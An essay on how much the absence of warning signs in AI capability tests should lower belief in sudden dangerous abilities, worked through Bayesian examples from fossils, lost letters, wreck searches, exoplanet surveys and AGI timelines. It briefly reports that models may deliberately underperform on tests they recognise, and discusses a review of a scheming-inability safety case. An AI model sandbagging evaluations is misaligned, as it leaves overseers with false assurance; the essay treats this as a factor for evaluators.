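# How much the absence of warning signs should count against sudden AI capabilities

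## What a missing sign can and cannot show

Developers usually test a new AI model before release for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. Many of these tests turn up nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), which gives test results for the model Claude Opus 5.5, reports "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" in cybersecurity.

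A result like this is a null result, meaning an observation that could have shown a warning sign and did not. A warning sign is an observation that is more likely if the ability is close than if it is not. Some people take null results as reassurance. Others reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and add that some abilities may arrive abruptly, in which case a clean test in spring is a poor guide to abilities in autumn. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists worries of both kinds among the limitations of its own safety argument: models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, meaning the size of the model and the computing power put into it.

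Probability theory determines whether a null result should raise or lower a belief and shows which few quantities determine by how much, but it cannot settle the amount on its own.

### Degrees of belief and Bayes' theorem

A probability can be either the frequency of an outcome over imagined repeats of the same experiment or one person's degree of belief (Cousins, 2018, *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*). Claims about future AI abilities need degrees of belief, because nobody can repeat next year many times and count how often a model learns to design a pathogen. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising degrees of belief, is valid under either meaning of probability.

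The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the underlying step. When evidence comes in, drop the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then scale up the possibilities that remain by a common factor until they sum to one. If one surviving possibility was twice as probable as another, it stays twice as probable. For uncertain tests it is easier to work with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 40% is odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.67. Bayes' theorem then takes a short form:

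posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds represent belief before the observation, and the posterior odds represent belief after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

The likelihood ratio for a null result is (1 − detection probability) / (1 − false-alarm rate). The detection probability is the chance that the test shows a sign when there is one to find, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it shows an apparent sign when the hypothesis is false.

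Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives illustrative figures for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to draw harmful output from it. Suppose a campaign of attacks succeeds with probability 0.9 if the model is unsafe and 0.1 if it is safe. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and someone who thought the model was 50% likely to be unsafe should lower that estimate to 10%. If the attacks are so aggressive that they also succeed against safe models with probability 0.85, the ratio becomes 0.1/0.15, and the estimate falls only to 40%. If the two success rates are equal, a failed campaign provides no evidence either way. Readers therefore need testers to publish how often their attacks succeed against safe models as well as unsafe ones.

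### Why absence must count, and why it may count for very little

Taken literally, the motto is false. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives this from one line of probability theory. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the sign:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Belief before looking for the sign equals the average of the two possible beliefs after looking, each weighted by its probability. An average lies between the values it averages, so if seeing the sign would raise belief, not seeing it must lower belief. The size of the possible rise times its probability must also equal the size of the possible fall times its probability.

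That balance is also why the fall can be tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior is 50%, the detection probability is 5% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. A sign would raise belief to 98%, but the chance of seeing one is only about 2.5%. Otherwise, belief slips from 50% to 48.7%. If the detection probability were 95%, the absence of a sign would lower belief to about 5%. Absence is evidence of absence in both cases, but in the first it is very weak evidence.

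The rule also forbids treating both early signs and their absence as proof that dangerous AI is near. Judges in witch trials reasoned the same way. Yudkowsky cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who wrote in 1631 that a frightened prisoner was judged guilty because she was afraid, and a calm one because witches put on a bold front.

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives three conditions for the absence of a sign to count as evidence against a hypothesis. The person must not already be certain of the hypothesis, the sign must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, and the person must take all their background knowledge into account. In Stephens's example, a person staying in a snowbound cabin sees no bear tracks. This is evidence that no bear came by if the person looked outside, but not if they stayed in bed, where they would have seen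 no tracks either way. It also isn't evidence if a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks. AI tests may have a problem similar to the friend, since Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise as tests. The more likely a capable model is to do this, the less a failed test counts as evidence that a model lacks the ability.

Stephens acknowledges that the proof shows only whether a missing sign should raise or lower a probability, not by how much. The dispute about AI is almost entirely about the amount.

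### Fossils, nets and harmless answers

The philosopher Elliott Sober used an example from evolution to study how much a missing sign should count against a hypothesis. If two living species share an ancestor, there were probably once creatures intermediate in form between them, and some of those may have left fossils. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a commentary on Sober, imagines an expedition that completes its digging plan and reports whether it found such a fossil. The first hypothesis to consider is just that the intermediate creature existed. If it never existed, the chance of finding its fossil is zero, so a find proves that it existed, however rare fossils are. Finding nothing is certain if the creature never existed, but it is also very likely if the creature did exist, because most creatures never fossilise and most fossils stay in the ground. If an existing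 creature had a 1% chance of being found (an invented figure), the likelihood ratio of finding nothing, for existence against non-existence, would be 0.99.

This asymmetry comes from the rarity of fossils, and it disappears where evidence ought to be plentiful. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, traces the motto to 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard credited it to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists thought that the sea had once covered much of Britain and that drifting ice had dropped the odd boulders found there. Bell replied that a sea that high would have left traces in countless places across the country, and that almost none had been found.

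Kaur's figures for AI tests show the same dependence on rates. Suppose a model gives only harmless answers to a test of 520 prompts, the size of a public set called AdvBench. We can then compare the hypothesis that it gives harmful answers at some stated rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. If the higher rate is one in a hundred, the result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07 and lowers belief in that rate from 50% to 7%. If it is one in a thousand, the ratio is 0.77 and belief falls from 50% to 44%. If it is one in a hundred thousand, the ratio is about 0.997 and belief stays very close to 50%.

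A clean result can even be stronger evidence than a failure. Kaur calculates that, with 520 prompts, this is true whenever the higher of the two hypothesised rates of harmful answers is above roughly one in 750. If that rate is one in a hundred, a single harmful answer favours the safer hypothesis, because the less safe model should have produced about five. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent trials, which they are not if many are near-copies of the same question. Even so, it is a counterexample to the careless reading of the fossil case, that positive findings always outweigh negative ones.

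Some tests cannot detect a warning sign at all. In Sober's example, someone hauls a net out of a lake and finds only large fish in it. If the holes in the net let every small fish escape, the catch would look the same whether all the fish in the lake are large or only half are. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so the catch does not favor either hypothesis, and more hauls with the same net would not help. An AI test can have the same flaw if it gives no credit for a nearly finished task, or if the testers put little effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get a model to show what it can do.

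### Who decides how likely a find was?

The argument so far depends on the detection probability, but Strevens objects that nobody knows it. Estimating the expedition's chance of finding a fossil requires views about where the creature lived, what ate it, how its bones might have been buried and how the diggers chose their sites, and scientists disagree about all of these. Strevens therefore reads the motto as a claim about objective evidence, meaning evidence whose strength informed people can agree on. A find is objective evidence in this sense. If the creature never existed, the chance of finding its fossil is zero, so a find overwhelmingly supports its existence even if the chance of finding one was small. When the question is whether the two species share an ancestor, the disputed probabilities of fossilisation and discovery appear on both sides of the ratio and roughly cancel. They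 do not cancel when the expedition finds nothing. Everyone can agree that the failure counts against the creature's existence, but they can still disagree about how much, with one person concluding that it probably never existed and another that the digging has barely begun.

This describes much of the argument over AI warning signs. Two people can agree that a clean test counts against a capability but differ tenfold on how strongly, because they disagree about how likely the test was to show a sign. Strevens admits that the position has an extreme consequence, which is that fruitless searching would never count as scientific evidence against a thing's existence unless it covered everywhere. The position also requires more agreement than is necessary. If one person thinks a test would catch an ability 50% of the time and another thinks 90%, they can still agree that a null result at least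 halves the odds that the ability is present, provided both accept that the false-alarm rate is negligible. A minimum detection probability is enough for that, and it is easier to establish for tests that can be repeated and modified than for searches for buried bones.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of the argument that models lack the abilities needed for scheming, which roughly means pursuing hidden aims while evading oversight. The argument relied heavily on tasks that models had failed. The reviewers asked whether the tasks were a reasonable stand-in for the ability, whether the poor results were robust, and whether the failures would also occur in real use. On situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that current models do not reliably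 show the particular behaviours tested. They valued the exercise for the discipline it imposed but did not find its outputs directly useful, which seems about right for a calculation whose main input is a judgement call.

Philosophers such as Sober hold that absence is strong evidence only where one had good reason to expect a find. Brewer objects that geologists argue from absence without such a reason. Geologists disagree by billions of years about when plate tectonics began. Some think that certain rocks, including blueschist, form only when one plate slides beneath another. Apart from a few older exceptions, those rocks appear in the record only from about a billion years ago onwards, so the geologist Robert Stern concludes that the present episode of plate tectonics began no earlier than that. Yet very old rocks mostly get destroyed, so finding older examples was never highly likely.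 Brewer defends the practice on pragmatic grounds, because provisionally treating the absence as real gives researchers a reason to investigate the assumptions behind it, such as whether erosion would have removed the rocks or whether a hotter Earth would have made them at all.

That is good advice about research, and it applies to AI too. When tests show no sign, checking whether they would have shown one is better than feeling relieved or ignoring the result. The advice is weaker as an objection to the probability calculation. Stern argues largely that the rocks would have survived. One argument is that different rocks should erode at different rates, yet their frequencies rise and fall together, so erosion cannot have wiped out the record. If that is right, the detection probability was higher than the critics supposed, and the absence is strong evidence on the ordinary account. Otherwise,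 the absence is a reason to investigate further but should hardly change what we believe. Brewer's other example, the coelacanth, shows the risk of not checking whether evidence would have been found. Palaeontologists long believed that this fish had died out in the Cretaceous because they had found no later fossils, until a living one was discovered off South Africa in 1938.

### Presence, nearness and abruptness

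"There has been no sign of it" can be a reply to at least three questions about an AI ability, and the same null result counts differently as evidence on each.

A missing sign can bear on three questions. The first is presence, or whether an existing model already has the ability undetected. The detection probability here depends mostly on elicitation, so a better test today could change the answer without any change in the model. The second is nearness, or whether the ability will arrive soon. The useful signs are now weaker versions of the ability and partial successes, and the chance of seeing them depends on the warning interval, the period before arrival when they are visible. Someone who looks once a year for signs that appear only in the last month will usually miss them. The third is abruptness, or whether the ability will come without a run-up, whenever it comes. A test that finds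 no sign cannot answer this directly, because a gradual rise and a sudden jump both look flat long before the ability arrives.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, offers a way to define abruptness. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) It counts an advance as a discontinuity when the advance pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would have led one to expect. The size of the jump is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In one series of ratings for chess programs, the group finds a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. Such estimates depend on a judgement about how to extend the old trend.

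The definition works poorly when the starting value is zero. The first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which on this measure is infinitely many years of progress in a day, so AI Impacts treats first appearances separately. AI abilities often look like first appearances, since a model either completes a task or does not. A discontinuous capability is therefore better described as an ability that goes from absent to usable within a step of time, computing power or training that is small compared with the previous trend.

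Whether AI progress is abrupt is a separate question from how soon it comes or how fast it is. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano as saying that continuity means there will be merely very powerful AI before there is incredibly powerful AI. In his example, an AI that can drive 50% economic growth arrives before one that can drive 100%, probably years before. Such growth would be very fast by any historical standard, but the weaker AI would still serve as a warning of the stronger one.

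### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose no existing model has a certain dangerous ability, and someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the ability will arrive soon (within two years) and gradually, a 10% chance that it will arrive soon and abruptly, and a 60% chance that it will not arrive soon. They then test for early signs. If the ability is coming soon and gradually, the test should usually detect something, so the chance of seeing no sign is only 20%. If it is coming soon and abruptly, there is little to detect, so the chance is 90%. If it is not coming soon, the chance is 98%, because the test gives a false alarm 2% of the time.

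The test shows no sign. Multiplying each prior by its chance of no sign gives 0.06, 0.09 and 0.588, and dividing each of these by their total, 0.738, gives the updated probabilities. The last column shows what they would have been if a sign had appeared.

| Hypothesis | Before the test | Chance of no sign | After no sign | After a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and gradual | 30% | 20% | 8% | 92% |
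| Soon and abrupt | 10% | 90% | 12% | 4% |
| Not soon | 60% | 98% | 80% | 5% |

The probability of "soon" has halved, from 40% to 20%, and the abrupt share of "soon" has risen from 25% to 60%. Both changes occur because a gradual arrival would probably have produced warning signs, so their absence rules out most of the gradual cases. Most of the probability those cases held moves to "not soon", under which an absence of signs was most likely. The cases that remain in "soon" are largely ones that would have shown no signs anyway.

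The probability of a soon and abrupt arrival has also risen slightly in absolute terms, from 10% to 12%. This evidence cannot raise it much further. Even if a gradual arrival were certain to show a sign, so that seeing none ruled it out, the figure would reach only 13%, because most of the probability lost by the gradual case would go to "not soon". Anyone who thinks an abrupt arrival is likely must have thought so before the test or have other evidence.

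Different inputs change the picture, and they show where people who disagree should look:

| Change to the invented numbers | "Soon" after no sign | Abrupt share of "soon" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% |
| Weak test: no sign in 85% of gradual cases | 37% | 26% |
| Abrupt arrivals also leave signs: no sign in only 20% of cases | 12% | 25% |
| Prior of 1% for soon and abrupt, 39% for soon and gradual | 13% | 10% |

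A weak test leaves both beliefs almost unchanged. If abrupt arrivals leave as many signs as gradual ones, the absence of signs is strong evidence against "soon" but has no bearing on abruptness. The last row uses a 1% prior for readers who find 10% too high. AI Impacts regards large jumps as very rare in technology generally and was unconvinced by the arguments that AI would be an exception. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, lists ten technological events that clearly amounted to more than a century of earlier progress at once, along with 53 smaller or less certain ones. With the 1% prior, the abrupt share still quadruples, but only to 10%. The absence of signs multiplies the odds of abrupt against gradual by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2) under either prior, so whether the result is worth worrying about depends on the prior.

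People can easily slip from the sound half of this reasoning into an unsound inference. Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* gives an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942, before the internment of Japanese Americans, Earl Warren, then a senior official in California, testified at a congressional hearing. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, Warren called this the most ominous sign of all, because it convinced him that the sabotage was being timed, like Pearl Harbor. He could have said that if saboteurs existed, their inactivity made it more likely that they were waiting to launch a single coordinated attack, which is the step from a quarter to 60%. Instead, he took the inactivity as evidence that saboteurs existed. It was evidence against their existence, because an absence of sabotage is more likely if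 there are no saboteurs than if there are saboteurs with a secret plan.

The sound half does matter for planning. Suppose a government plans to start preparing when the first sign appears. This helps mainly if the ability arrives gradually. Before the test in the example, gradual cases made up three quarters of the chance that the ability would arrive soon, and after it they make up two fifths. So although the ability is now less likely to arrive soon, the plan would help in a smaller share of the cases where it does.

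## Fruitless searches: a letter in a desk and life on other planets

Someone waiting for a new AI ability gets a series of null results, and how much each one should shift their belief depends on what the earlier ones have already ruled out. A puzzle about a lost letter shows how to calculate this.

### The desk problem

The puzzle comes from *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994). You are looking for a letter. Your assistant puts letters in your desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the rest of the time. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. You open several drawers and find nothing. What is the chance now that the letter is in the desk, and what is the chance that it is in the next drawer?

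Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* sets out the quickest solution, which adds two imaginary locked drawers to stand for everywhere else the letter could be. The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten drawers, eight of which you can open. After you have found i drawers empty, 10 − i remain, all still equally likely, and you can open 8 − i of them. So the chance that the letter is in the desk is (8 − i)/(10 − i), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − i).

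| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/10 = 80% | 1/10 = 10% |
| 1 | 7/9 = 78% | 1/9 = 11% |
| 4 | 4/6 = 67% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 7 | 1/3 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% |

Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any number of drawers n and any prior L that the letter is in the desk. If it is in the desk, the chance that the first i drawers are empty is (n − i)/n. If it is elsewhere, they are certain to be empty. Therefore:

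chance that it is in the desk = L(n − i) / (n − Li)

chance that it is in the next drawer = L / (n − Li)

The second line is the first divided by the n − i drawers that remain.

Each empty drawer rules out one place in the desk and none elsewhere, so the chance that the letter is in the desk at all falls. The chance that it is in the next drawer rises, because fewer drawers are left. If the search could turn up something dangerous instead, each step is riskier than the last even though the overall danger is falling. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with a party in a Graham Greene novel, where six guests may each pull a Christmas cracker. The host says that five contain large cheques and one contains a bomb, but the bomb may be a hoax. Suppose the chance that it is real is 50%. The first guest faces a risk of 1 in 12. If five guests survive, the sixth faces a risk of 1 in 7, although the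 chance that there was ever a bomb has dropped from 50% to the same 1 in 7. One guest pushes to the front because she thinks the odds will never be as good again. She gains nothing, because every position carries the same risk of 1 in 12 before the game starts, and later guests face worse odds only if the game gets that far.

The chance of the next step being the dangerous one grows by a factor of n/(n − Li), which stays below 1/(1 − L), so the prior L limits how much the risk can rise. With a prior of 50%, the risk can almost double. With a prior of 10%, it can rise by about a ninth at most, however many drawers turn out to be empty. Anyone who argues that a long absence of warning signs has made the next step far more dangerous must therefore have been fairly sure from the start that the danger lay somewhere in the range.

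### How people answer it

Falk and colleagues gave 61 students (36 psychology undergraduates and 25 in their last year of high school) the desk problem and an equivalent problem about a late bus that may have stopped running. Each student answered one question about the overall chance and one about the next step, with one asking for numbers and the other only for the direction of change. In their answers, 35 students correctly had the overall chance falling and 27 had the chance at the next step rising, but only 12 got both directions right, and none gave a correct set of numbers.

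Two thirds of the answers, 81 of 122, came from holding one of the two probabilities constant. In 43 of them, the overall chance that the letter was in the desk stayed at 80%. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" wrote one student. By that reasoning, the last unopened drawer has an 80% chance of holding the letter, when the right figure is 33%. In the other 38 answers, each unopened drawer kept its original 10%, so the probability for the desk fell to 70% after one empty drawer, 40% after four and 10% after seven. That is too fast, because each time a drawer turns out to be empty, part of its probability should be added to the unopened drawers.

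Falk and colleagues suggest that students treated the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it describes what the searcher knows. Some had also learned in statistics class that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, and applied this to drawers, where past failures do matter. Drawing the two locked drawers helped a good deal. A third of the answers from 54 new students were then correct, as were more than half in a later survey. But nobody in either group went on to solve the bus problem.

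Both mistakes are easy to make about AI. A forecaster who gave some ability a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and who still says 50% in late 2029 after seeing no sign of it, is holding the overall chance constant. Another who started at 10% a year and repeats that figure every January is holding the chance at each step constant. The second forecaster can be right, but only if the chance in each year doesn't depend on what happened in earlier years.

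### Forgetful and careless searchers

The searcher in the desk problem remembers which drawers are empty and never overlooks a letter. Suppose instead that a professor forgets each drawer as soon as she closes it and picks the next one at random from all eight. Statisticians call this search with replacement. If the letter is in the desk, each look has a 1 in 8 chance of finding it, so the chance of i failures in a row is (7/8)^i. Because she never rules out a drawer, her failures don't narrow the search within the desk. They only make it more likely that the letter is elsewhere, so the chance that it is in the next drawer and the chance that it is in the desk at all both fall towards zero.

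A careless searcher keeps track of which drawers have been searched but misses the letter half the time when it is in the drawer being searched. If the searcher has not found the letter after i drawers, the chance that it is in the desk is (8 − i/2)/(10 − i/2).

| Failed looks | Forgetful: in the desk | Forgetful: next look finds it | Careless: in the desk | Careless: next look finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
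| 0 | 80% | 10% | 80% | 5% |
| 1 | 78% | 9.7% | 79% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 70% | 8.8% | 75% | 6.3% |
| 7 | 61% | 7.6% | 69% | 7.7% |

After searching all eight drawers and finding nothing, a careful searcher knows that the letter is somewhere else, but the careless one should still think it 67% likely to be in the desk.

This difference mattered a great deal in the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Two ships spent a month listening for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders, and other teams later scanned parts of the seabed with sonar. None of these searches found the wreck. Stone, Keller and colleagues then mapped the probability of its location using 75,000 possible positions (*Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, 2014). They multiplied the weight of each position by the chance that the earlier searches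 would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights. They gave the listening ships a 77% chance of hearing a beacon within range, so positions that the ships had covered kept 23% of their weight before rescaling. Because they doubted that the beacons had survived the crash, they also made a second map that assumed both beacons had failed.

The next search found the wreck within a week, in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly and that the second map marked as highly probable. Investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, and it gave no signal. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that searchers who had ruled out the covered area would not have found the wreck. More listening would not have helped them either, because repeated passes can make up for a searcher's carelessness but not for a dead beacon.

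### An ability at an unknown level of compute

Suppose that an AI ability appears once training compute passes some unknown threshold. Developers keep training with more compute, so each doubling is like opening the next drawer in a search without replacement. If the threshold has an 80% chance of lying within the next eight doublings and is equally likely to be in any of them, the first table applies. After four doublings without the ability appearing, the chance that it appears at the next one has risen from 10% to 17%.

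The rise depends on spreading the probability evenly over a limited range of compute. Suppose instead that the first doubling has a 40% chance of containing the threshold, the second 20%, the third 10% and so on, which still adds up to 80%. After one uneventful doubling the risk of the next is 33%, and after two it is 25%. The chance for the next doubling now falls along with the chance that the threshold is there at all, even though nobody has searched the same place twice. People who say that an ability is overdue need a reason to expect it within a limited range of compute.

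An ability that depends on someone having a new idea is more like the forgetful search. If the chance of having the idea is the same every year, a year without it doesn't raise the chance for the next, and a long run of such years mainly suggests that there may be no such idea to find.

Tests also miss things, so developers are careless searchers to some degree. But they have an advantage over the professor. Models trained beyond the threshold should all have the ability, so a test of the newest model also searches all the earlier drawers again. Suppose four doublings have gone by, with a clean test after each, and a test catches the ability half the time when it is present. If the tests miss independently, there is a 14% chance that the newest model already has the ability. If instead a single flaw has a 50% chance of hiding the ability from every test, as the dead beacons hid the wreck,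 the chance is 25%. I would guess that real tests fall somewhere between the two, so developers have a reason to vary the method rather than repeat it.

### Silence when there is no list of drawers

Often nobody can list the places where a thing might be, and the best substitute is a rate at which signs of it should turn up. If events happen independently at a constant average rate r, the chance of seeing none over a time t is exp(−rt). At one event per decade, the chance of seeing none in thirty years is exp(−3), or about 5%. Kipping (2021), in *Black Swans in Astronomical Data*, applies the formula to one-off events in the sky and notes that t can also stand for sample size or effort. The formula also requires observers to keep looking in the same way.

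Silence is much less surprising when the rate is unknown. Suppose an astronomer sees a strange flash after a year of watching. If she knew that such flashes came once a year on average, the probability of seeing none in the next nine years would be about 1 in 8,000. If she has only the single flash to go on, Kipping's calculation puts that probability at 10%, because she may have been lucky to see something rare.

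The formula also leads to a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If each of n independent trials has a chance p of producing an event, the chance of no events is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So n null results put the rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers of clean trials needed to put the rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1% as 29, 299 and 2,995. The trials must be independent and resemble real use. By this rule, the 520 harmless answers in Kaur's example put the rate of harmful ones below about 0.6%.

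"95% confidence" means that any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. A sensible estimate of the rate also depends on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a doctor would hardly expect the new one to be twelve times worse. With a prior centred on the old rate, the upper limit falls to 0.11%.

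Quoting the higher limit looks cautious, but it can overstate the false-alarm rate after a long period without alarms, making people too quick to dismiss the first real one. The newborn daughter of one of the three was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking 3/13,000 as the false-alarm rate gives her roughly a 2% chance of having the disorder. Her father and his colleagues used everything known about the test and put the chance at about 5%.

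### Surveys for life on other planets

Astronomers plan to examine a few dozen Earth-like planets for gases that living things might produce. In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) simulated surveys of up to 100 planets that found nothing on any of them. With perfect observations, about 40 planets with nothing found are enough to conclude with 99.9% confidence that fewer than 20% of such planets have the feature being searched for, and about 80 are enough to lower that limit to 10%. The choice among the five priors they tried mattered fairly little after 20 to 50 planets.

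That holds better for upper limits than for best estimates. After 20 empty planets, a flat prior, which treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives a best estimate of 1 in 22, or 4.5%, the same as Laplace's rule of succession. The most pessimistic of the five priors, which puts nearly all its weight close to 0% and 100%, gives 0.025%. The two estimates are only a few percentage points apart, but one is 180 times the other. That difference would matter if the event were a disaster, though it may not matter much for a survey of planets.

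Angerhausen and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of faulty observation. If half the planets do not belong in the sample, astronomers can compensate by observing twice as many. Misreading a planet that has the feature is worse. With 20% of observations misread, the best estimate never falls below 20%, however large the survey. This floor comes from the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a fifth of all the planets examined have the feature and the observers missed it. If the observers instead missed a fifth of the planets that had the feature, the upper limit would be only about a quarter higher than with perfect observations, and it would keep falling as the survey grew.

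Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, compares the hypothesis that no planet has a detectable sign of life with the hypothesis that a share f of them do. Ignoring false alarms, a search of N planets is certain to find no sign under the first hypothesis, and has a probability of (1 − f)^N of finding none under the second. Averaged over a uniform prior for f, that probability is 1/(N + 1). The likelihood ratio in favour of absence is therefore N + 1, so finding no sign on nine planets favours absence by a factor of ten.

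Most of the strength of this result comes from the prior, since nine planets are a tiny sample of a galaxy. A uniform prior gives a 50% chance that more than half of all planets have the sign, if any do. Nine empty planets practically rule out that possibility, which makes it more likely that no planet has the sign. Other priors give very different answers. The first three below are Kipping's, and the last applies the same calculation for someone who thinks that life, if it exists elsewhere, is rare.

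| Prior for the share of planets with the sign, if any have it | Support for absence after 25 empty planets | Empty planets needed for tenfold support |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 100% | 26 times | 9 |
| Jeffreys prior (more weight near 0 and 100%) | 8.9 times | 32 |
| Prior that makes every number of detections equally likely | 5.1 times | 99 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1% | 1.1 times | 999 |

The simulations and the table are compatible because they concern different questions. Finding no life on a few dozen planets can show that life is not common, whatever one's prior. But it provides little evidence about whether life is absent or merely rare, so that conclusion depends mostly on the prior.

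False alarms make it even harder to establish that life is present, because an unknown natural process might imitate the sign at an unknown rate. With uniform priors for both life and imitation, Kipping finds that 12,366 planets would all have to show the sign before the evidence favoured life by a factor of ten. Most warning signs can also give false alarms, since few are as unambiguous as a fossil.

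### Why successive AI models are not like planets

All these calculations treat planets as draws from one population. They assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations makes no difference, so an empty planet counts the same whether astronomers look at it first or last. De Finetti's theorem shows that if such a sequence could go on indefinitely, one can treat the observations as independent draws at a single unknown rate. Even planets fit this assumption imperfectly. Angerhausen and colleagues mention that life might spread between planets in the same system, and that the Sun's neighbourhood may not be typical of the galaxy.

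*A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that the assumption of independence fits repeated attempts by one AI model at one task well. But in its data, different models failed on the same items far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent given each item's difficulty. The median excess was 57%.

With successive models the order matters too, because each new one usually has more compute and better training than the last. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also raises a fundamental concern, which is that the developer will be actively working to introduce many of the abilities whose absence the safety argument relies on. The search for life on other planets has no equivalent problem, because nobody is trying to put life there.

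The mistake can be large. Suppose that ten successive models have shown no sign of an ability, and that the tests would have caught it. If each model had the same chance of showing the ability, as in the planet example, the exact version of the rule of three would put the chance for the next one below 26%. But if the hazard, the rt in the formula for no events, doubles with each model, the first ten hazards add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 units, and the next model's hazard alone is 1,024. With the same record, we could then conclude only that the chance for the next model is below 95%.

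## Waiting for general AI since 1956

The longest-running null result in AI is the absence of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers launched the field at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and AGI has been one of its central aims ever since. Seventy years later nobody has built it, and sceptics often take this as a reason to think that it is still far away. The strength of this reason depends on what one believed in 1956, when one starts counting, and what one counts. The record is also a crude test, because it shows only whether AGI arrived each year and leaves out partial successes.

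### A coin of unknown weight

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon modeled the wait for AGI as a series of yearly coin tosses, each deciding whether AGI arrives that year. The coin is weighted by an unknown amount, and 56 tosses have failed so far.

| Chance of AGI in each year | Chance of 56 years without it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10^56 |
| 10% | 0.3% |
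| 1% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% |

Someone who began by thinking a 10% and a 1% yearly chance of AGI equally likely should, after 56 years without it, favour 1% by about 200 to 1. But the same 56 years favour 0.0001% over 1% by less than 2 to 1, even though AGI would typically take about a century at 1% and about a million years at 0.0001%. The wait is strong evidence that AGI was not easy, but almost no evidence about how hard it is beyond that.

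In this model, the chance of success is the same on every toss, but the estimate of it should fall with each failure, because each failure is evidence about how the coin is weighted. Calculating the probability for next year requires a prior over the possible weights.

### Laplace's rule and its first year

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed such a prior when he asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and gave that chance a flat prior, like the one in the planet surveys. The chance of success on the next trial, after s successes in N trials, is then (s + 1)/(N + 2), a result called the rule of succession. It works as if one had seen one success and one failure before the count began, and after N straight failures it gives 1/(N + 2).

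Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Nobody had built AGI in the 64 years to the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failure in all of the next 16 years was 65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was therefore about 20%.

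Davidson calculated the 20% figure in order to reject it. By the same rule, someone at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, as everyone knew in 1956. The 20% figure has the same flaw, because the calculation includes the record of failure but leaves out the good reasons for doubt that existed before that record began.

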